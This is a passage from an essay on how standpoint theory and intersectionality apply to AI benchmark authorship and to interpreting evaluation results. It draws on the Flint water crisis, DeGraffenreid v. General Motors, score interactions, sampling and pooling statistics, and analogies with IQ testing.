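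Critics also accuse standpoint theory of essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share a nature that gives them the same knowledge. Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist ever believed this. Tilton (2024) concludes in *That's Above My Paygrade* that men can achieve feminist standpoints, since a standpoint doesn't depend on a shared nature. Mansbridge justifies including a group on historical grounds, such as past exclusion from voting, so the need to include it can end when the barriers do. These replies answer the charge but make the theory harder to use, because a test maker can't identify a standpoint from a demographic form. Somebody has to judge who has achieved one, and may favour people who agree with them.

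Members of a group also disagree, and demographic details predict an individual's ratings poorly. This is a bigger problem for claims about whose labels are correct than for claims about what a test should cover. Harding accepts that women's lives conflict with each other and recommends starting from many of them, which can work when authors choose topics. If one Muslim author wants to test for insults to religion and another wants to test for the suppression of religious criticism, a suite can include both. But an answer key may need a single verdict on whether a particular comment is offensive.

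Expertise, rather than social position, may explain why some authors write better tests. An experienced social worker who has never been poor may know more about failures in the benefits system than someone who has applied once. Position and expertise often go together, since people who depend on a system have reason to study it, but researchers could separate their effects. They could recruit both members of an affected group and outsiders, with and without long experience of the subject, and give all four sets of authors the same freedom to choose topics. Independent judges would then count the real faults that each set's test items revealed. If experienced outsiders did as well as experienced members, a test maker could recruit for experience alone.

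Even that result could fit standpoint theory, which holds that outsiders can achieve a standpoint. A defender could say that the successful outsiders had done so. The experiment would test the theory only if the researchers decided in advance which authors had a standpoint.

### Insiders and outsiders in Flint

Táíwò uses the poisoning of the water supply in Flint, Michigan, to show how different kinds of knowledge can combine. In April 2014 the city began taking its water from the Flint River. The emergency manager in charge, Darnell Earley, was African American, like many of the residents, but this did not lead him to prevent the harm. Táíwò doesn't say whether Earley missed the danger or ignored it. In either case, race was a poor guide to the position that mattered, which was having to drink the water.

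The people who drank the water noticed within a month that it was discoloured and smelled bad. But nobody can see or smell lead. The state's environmental agency, which had 50 trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. It later produced a report that put lead levels within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents and outside scientists, who had the laboratories to test samples from around the city, then together showed that the report was wrong.

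One case can't show how often insiders or outsiders find harms, but this one shows that neither sharing an identity with the victims nor having scientific training is always enough to protect them. Residents' lives raised the question and laboratory tests supplied much of the answer, which fits Harding's version of standpoint theory well. A test maker could copy this arrangement by collecting complaints from people who depend on a system and having specialists turn them into test items with reliable answer keys.

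### What positionality statements can do

Some researchers publish a positionality statement, a short account of their backgrounds and how these may have influenced their work. Readers of a benchmark paper could use such a statement to look for likely gaps. If everyone who wrote a housing-advice test has always owned a home, a tenants' organization has a reason to check the items on eviction. If enough authors published statements, researchers could also study whether authors' backgrounds are related to what their tests cover.

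A positionality statement can't show whether a test is good, because authors with similar backgrounds may have consulted widely and a varied team may have copied its items from one American website. Readers may treat an author's identity as a credential, which would encourage the deference that Táíwò criticizes. Authors may also have good reasons not to disclose their sexuality, religion or immigration status.

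Harding asks researchers to examine themselves and their community as critically as they examine their subject, and calls this "strong reflexivity". They can't do it alone, because the assumptions most likely to distort their work are the ones that everyone around them shares. An author can write "I am a middle-class American" without discovering what a middle-class American would overlook. Harding thinks discovering that requires the perspective of people whom the community has marginalized.

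A record of decisions would therefore be more useful than a list of the authors' identities. It could include the groups the authors consulted, the items those groups asked for and the reasons for any refusals. If tenants asked for questions about illegal eviction and the authors left those questions out because they lacked legal expertise, readers would know about the gap, and someone with that expertise could fill it.

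## Can test dimensions be treated like social categories?

Standpoint theory concerns the people who write a test, while intersectionality could help evaluators interpret the results. Intersectionality is the view that forms of disadvantage combine to produce harms that no single category reveals. Evaluation suites also sort their results into categories, such as language, task and type of harm, and a model may fail only on a combination of these, like one type of harm in one language. It is less clear how much of the theory applies when the categories describe test items instead of people.

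### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) developed the idea from lawsuits that Black women had brought against their employers. In one, five women sued General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis plant. According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal decision, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant employed only one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. It had hired some women to make seats and upholstery, but none of them were Black. By late 1973 it had 155 Black women among about 8,500 workers, in an area where Black women made up nearly 22% of the population.

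In January 1974, during a recession, GM laid off its most recently hired workers, as its union agreement required. The workforce fell by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, and every Black woman except the janitor lost her job.

The women argued that the layoff rule prolonged the effects of GM's earlier discrimination. In 1976 the trial court ruled that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex claim partly because GM had been hiring women for years, although those women were white. It accepted that the race claim might be valid but wanted to merge it with another lawsuit against GM. According to Crenshaw, the court in that lawsuit never considered the layoff rule. The trial judge also worried that protected groups would multiply by "permutation and combination".

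The appeals court did not fully accept this reasoning but upheld part of the decision on other grounds. Other courts rejected the single-category approach outright. *IV. The Race Plus Sex Theory of Discrimination* describes Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association, in which another appeals court held that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women.

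In Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, Moore had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so the court wouldn't let her represent all women or use the company's overall figures on women. She had to rely on figures for Black women alone. There were so few of them that promoting two would have given them their expected share of supervisors' jobs, and the court found this shortfall too small to suggest discrimination.

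Figures for a large group can hide harm to a smaller one, but there may be too little data on the smaller group alone to prove that harm.

### A failure that averages hide

Suppose a model answers the same number of items on two tasks, X and Y, in two languages, A and B.

| | Language A | Language B | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task X | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Task Y | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Language average | 70 | 70 | 70 |

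A report with one score per task and one per language would show four scores of 70. Someone who needs help with task Y in language A would not learn from it that the model fails half the time on that combination.

An evaluator can predict the score for a combination from the averages:

predicted score = task average + language average − overall average.

Here the prediction is always 70 + 70 − 70 = 70, and every real score differs from it by 20 points. Statisticians call this difference an interaction. If the four scores were instead 90, 70, 70 and 50, the weaker task and the weaker language would each average 60. The prediction for their combination would be 60 + 60 − 70 = 50, which is correct, so the averages alone would reveal the problem.

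The same pattern can occur with groups of people. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, quotes an example of a program that approves only Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the program approves half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people, but no Black women.

Real systems can have large interactions too. Gender Shades audited three face-analysis systems and found error rates of 1.7% to 7.1% for lighter-skinned women, 0.7% to 12.0% for darker-skinned men, and close to zero for lighter-skinned men. If the effects of gender and skin tone added up, the error rate for darker-skinned women would be at most about 19% (7.1 + 12.0). The actual rates were between 20.8% and 34.7%.

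### Too many combinations to test

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a suite varies the language, the task, the type of harm, the user's age and the length of the conversation, with ten levels of each. That makes 100,000 combinations, and at 100 items each, the suite would need 10 million items.

The individual scores would still be imprecise. If a model gets 80% of items right, the standard error of its score on 100 items is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. Even if its true accuracy were 80% on all 100,000 combinations, it would score below 70% on about 600 of them by chance. An evaluator who published the lowest scores would mostly be reporting random error.

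Sampling can recover much of the information. If an evaluator spreads 10,000 items evenly over the suite, every pair of levels, such as Swahili and legal advice, appears in 100 of them. That is enough to measure all 1,000 pairs with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, using a thousandth of the items. But the score for legal advice in Swahili averages over 1,000 combinations of harm, age and conversation length. If accuracy in one of those combinations fell from 80% to zero, the average would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

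Statistical pooling can also help by combining a group's own score with a prediction from related groups:

pooled score = w × observed score + (1 − w) × predicted score, with w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here s is the standard error of the observed score, and τ is how far combinations' scores typically differ from their predictions. Suppose the prediction is 80%, the observed score is 50% and τ is 5 points. With 100 items, s is about 4 points, w is 0.61 and the pooled score is 62%. With only four items, s is about 20 points, w is 0.06 and the pooled score is 78%. The low weight keeps the evaluator from overreacting to two wrong answers, but it would also hide a real failure.

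Pooling therefore depends on the groups being similar in the relevant way. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) suggests that a program with little data on Black women might learn some patterns from data on Black men, but only in very specific circumstances. It also recommends evaluating a system on every group for which data exist, even if its developers trained it with broader categories. The trial court in the GM case wrongly assumed this similarity when it treated the hiring of white women as evidence about Black women.

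### Power and history

Intersectionality is also a theory about why harms occur. A table of GM's jobs by race and sex would have shown that Black women were absent, but explaining their absence requires history. GM had excluded women from most assembly work, citing state laws that limited their working hours and kept them away from moving machinery. It had also hired no Black women for the jobs that were open to women. Black women later lost their jobs under the layoff rule because they had been hired late.

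A pairing of language and task has no history of oppression of its own. If a model is bad at programming questions in Swahili, it may have seen too little Swahili text about programming. Social history might help explain the shortage, for example if schools taught technical subjects only in English, but that history would belong to Swahili speakers rather than to the pairing.

Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, examined how AI fairness researchers use intersectionality. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning" and chose 30 papers from AI venues that cited scholarship on intersectionality. They checked each paper against six themes from that scholarship, including power, social context and social justice. Most papers reduced intersectionality to comparing a metric across demographic subgroups. Those that mentioned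 power mostly discussed it only within the process of building AI systems.

The review is small, and 19 of the papers may each have had only one coder. Because it covers research on fairness in machine learning, it doesn't show how often the makers of evaluation suites use the theory this way. But the distinction it draws matters for how a developer responds to a low score. More Swahili text might fix the programming problem. If a benefits chatbot fails disabled migrants because the rules it applies exclude them, more data would only help it apply those rules more accurately.

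Kong adds that equal rates across groups aren't necessarily fair. In one example, 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate program in philosophy, a field with very few Black women. If the program admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman, and the shortage continues. Whether the rates should differ is a moral question that can't be answered by measuring them. Equal scores across languages in an evaluation suite aren't necessarily fair either, because a model could be equally unsafe in all of them.

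### Categories that are not interchangeable

Social categories also differ from one another. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, objects to methods that treat race, sex, age and disability as values of a single variable. For example, one benchmark took 16 stereotypes, including that women should not work in science and technology, and applied each to every group on its list. It therefore counted "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although the usual stereotype is closer to the opposite. A model's response to that sentence reveals little about whether the model repeats prejudices people actually hold.

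Wang argues that researchers who move a method from one category to another should explain why it still works, not that every category needs its own method. A comparison of wages, for example, can work equally well for race, sex or disability.

Test dimensions differ from one another even more than social categories do. Languages correspond to groups of people who speak them, but tasks such as summarizing a document don't correspond to any group. Because ages are ordered, an evaluator can estimate a score for 40-year-olds from scores for people aged 30 and 50. Task types have no order, so an evaluator can't estimate a score for legal advice from scores for poetry and arithmetic. Comparing scores across languages also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in each language, and faulty translations can destroy it. A 10-point drop matters far more on a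 test of refusing to help with biological weapons than on a grammar test.

### Where to stop dividing

The trial judge's worry about permutations has a counterpart in philosophy. If "women" hides differences between Black and white women, then "Black women" hides differences between rich and poor Black women, and so on. Any group average can mislead about individuals (the ecological fallacy), and dividing the group leaves the same problem in the smaller groups.

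Kong argues that anyone who defines fairness as equal results across subgroups faces a dilemma about how many attributes to combine. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce 2³⁰ subgroups, more than a billion, and many have no members. But a researcher who uses fewer attributes has to choose which ones count, and may leave out the group that a system harms. Some researchers include only groups with enough data, which excludes people whom discrimination has kept out of the data, much as the lack of Black women at Hughes Helicopters weakened Moore's case.

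Sometimes the system doesn't include the category. Kong describes what happens when Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, goes through American airport scanners. The operator has to press a button for male or female, and the scanner flags Costanza-Chock's body as suspicious either way. An evaluator who compared error rates using the scanner's own categories would get no separate result for nonbinary passengers.

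Wang replies that endless division is a serious problem only in the abstract. Crenshaw needed only two races and two sexes to make the argument, and an evaluator can likewise choose groups according to the purpose of the test. This works when the purpose is specific. A hospital in Kolkata could reasonably divide medical questions by language (Bengali or Hindi), the patient's age and whether the patient can read, and ignore programming skill. Choosing groups is harder for a general-purpose model because nobody can list its uses in advance.

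Evaluators also need to keep the broader categories. In *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality Revisited*, Lawford-Smith and Phelan (2021) argue that feminism should consider combined categories as well as single ones. A law that banned only combined discrimination would not protect a middle-class white woman whose employer discriminates against her because of her sex. Lawford-Smith and Phelan also want evidence that a combined harm is more than the sum of its parts. They accept that this is true in some cases, such as that of Black women who hesitated to report assaults by Black men because doing so might reinforce a racist stereotype, but not in several of Crenshaw's examples.

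The comparison is useful because an interaction gives "more than the sum" a definite meaning for test scores, at least once the evaluator has chosen a scale. Lawford-Smith and Phelan argue that if combined oppression is more than the sum of its parts, nobody can work backwards from it to racism or sexism alone. But with test scores, an evaluator who knows the score and weight of every combination can calculate every average, so publishing the detailed table loses no information.

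An evaluator can stop dividing test results into smaller groups when a further split would be unlikely to change the decision at hand or would leave too few items to measure anything. In the second case, the report should describe the smaller groups as untested.

### Combined harms in incident reports

Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, looked for combined harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures and misuse. They had a language model analyse 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents using a structured rubric. It identified 1,513 harmed subjects and their identity categories with 98% accuracy.

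Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. Harm was up to three times as high for certain combinations of categories: adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites. Assessing only race and gender would miss much of this pattern.

The results are good evidence that combined harms occur, but weaker evidence of how common they are. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), another study of the same database, warns that the incidents in it are not representative of all AI harms. For example, a wrongly rejected loan application is less likely to become public than a fake video of a senator. The 98% accuracy measures how correctly the reports were read, so it can't correct for unreported incidents. Estimating risk would also require knowing how many people in each group the systems could have harmed.

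The presence of political elites counts against equating combined harm with combined oppression. Their wealth and prominence may make them attractive targets for a deepfake, but these are advantages in most other situations. The finding therefore supports looking at combinations in general, including those that a theory of disadvantage would not suggest.

### The comparison with biased IQ tests

Critics of AI benchmarks also draw on the history of intelligence testing. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that IQ tests and AI benchmarks both depend on ethical values, even in decisions that look purely technical. The word "intelligent" both describes and praises, so the makers of an IQ test have to decide which abilities deserve the praise. Some psychologists try to avoid this decision by using *g*, a statistical factor that reflects how people's scores on different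 mental tasks rise and fall together. But someone still has to choose the tasks, and *g* may vary with that choice.

Benchmark makers also have to decide what a score should predict. Psychologists defend IQ tests by pointing to correlations with education, jobs and health, outcomes that matter because people care about them. A benchmark for medical advice could aim to predict patients' health, their satisfaction or the hospital's costs, and a different model might rank first in each case.

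Both kinds of test can also be self-fulfilling. If schools give fewer resources to children with low scores, those children may do worse later, making the test seem accurate. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li see a similar loop when benchmarks favour one type of model. The type that scores well attracts money and researchers, which improves its scores further, while alternatives fall behind for lack of investment.

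The comparison is weaker when it comes to who a biased test harms. If a child who has never seen the sea loses marks on an IQ question about sailing, the score underestimates the child's ability, and the school may put the child in a lower class. With an AI benchmark, a model takes the test, but a bad test usually harms people who didn't take it. For example, a model that knows American law but little about South Korea can get a high score on a test about American housing. Tenants in Seoul may then trust its advice about their large housing deposits and lose money.

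The biased IQ test therefore underestimates the child's intelligence, while the American housing test overestimates how well the model serves the tenants. A psychologist might fix the IQ test by deleting the sailing question, because it measures experience of the sea instead of intelligence. An AI evaluator should instead add questions about Korean deposits because they are unfamiliar to the model.

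There are exceptions. A badly translated question can make a model seem less able than it is, just as the sailing question does with the child. A small company whose model is excellent in Swahili can also lose customers to a rival because the popular tests are in English. The company's staff, though not the model itself, then have a complaint much like the child's.

The comparison with social categories holds for the choice of tasks, the choice of what to predict and the feedback loop, but none of these is evidence that a particular benchmark is biased. A software company has good reason to use a programming test, and its values affect that choice without making the scores wrong. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li hold that once researchers have settled such background questions, they should judge the results by evidence alone.

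### Telling a useful borrowing from a misleading one

Defenders of these analogies can reply that they never claimed tasks suffer oppression. Ovalle and colleagues treat intersectionality as a way of looking at problems and say explicitly that they don't reject subgroup comparisons. Intersectionality can also help evaluators choose what to test. If they can test only a few hundred of 100,000 combinations, knowing who has done badly under similar systems is a better guide than chance. For example, Kong cites a report that airport scanners often raise false alarms over hairstyles common among Black women. That is a reason to test scanners on Black nonbinary passengers, even before anyone has data on them.

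Defenders can also point out that many test categories stand for people. "Medical advice in Telugu" pairs a task with a language, and it also stands for the Telugu-speaking patients who depend on that advice, some of whom may have no doctor nearby. Their situation affects how much harm a wrong answer does, so power and history matter again.

This reply is convincing when an evaluator can identify whom the failure affects and explain how. It doesn't help with a pairing such as long documents and spreadsheet formulas, where an ordinary search for interactions would work just as well. Relying on history can also lead evaluators to overlook unexpected failures, so some of the sample should be random.

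A practical rule is to restate the claim without the borrowed term and ask what evidence would disprove it. "This suite needs an intersectional analysis" might become "the model does worse on legal questions in Swahili than its Swahili and legal averages predict", which an evaluator can check with a few hundred items. If the claim is also that the failure is unjust, whoever makes it should name the people harmed and explain what they are owed. Saying that a benchmark "marginalizes" Swahili legal questions does neither, but an evaluator could do both by showing that a legal-aid chatbot gives Swahili-speaking tenants the wrong appeal deadline, after its developer tested it only in English.
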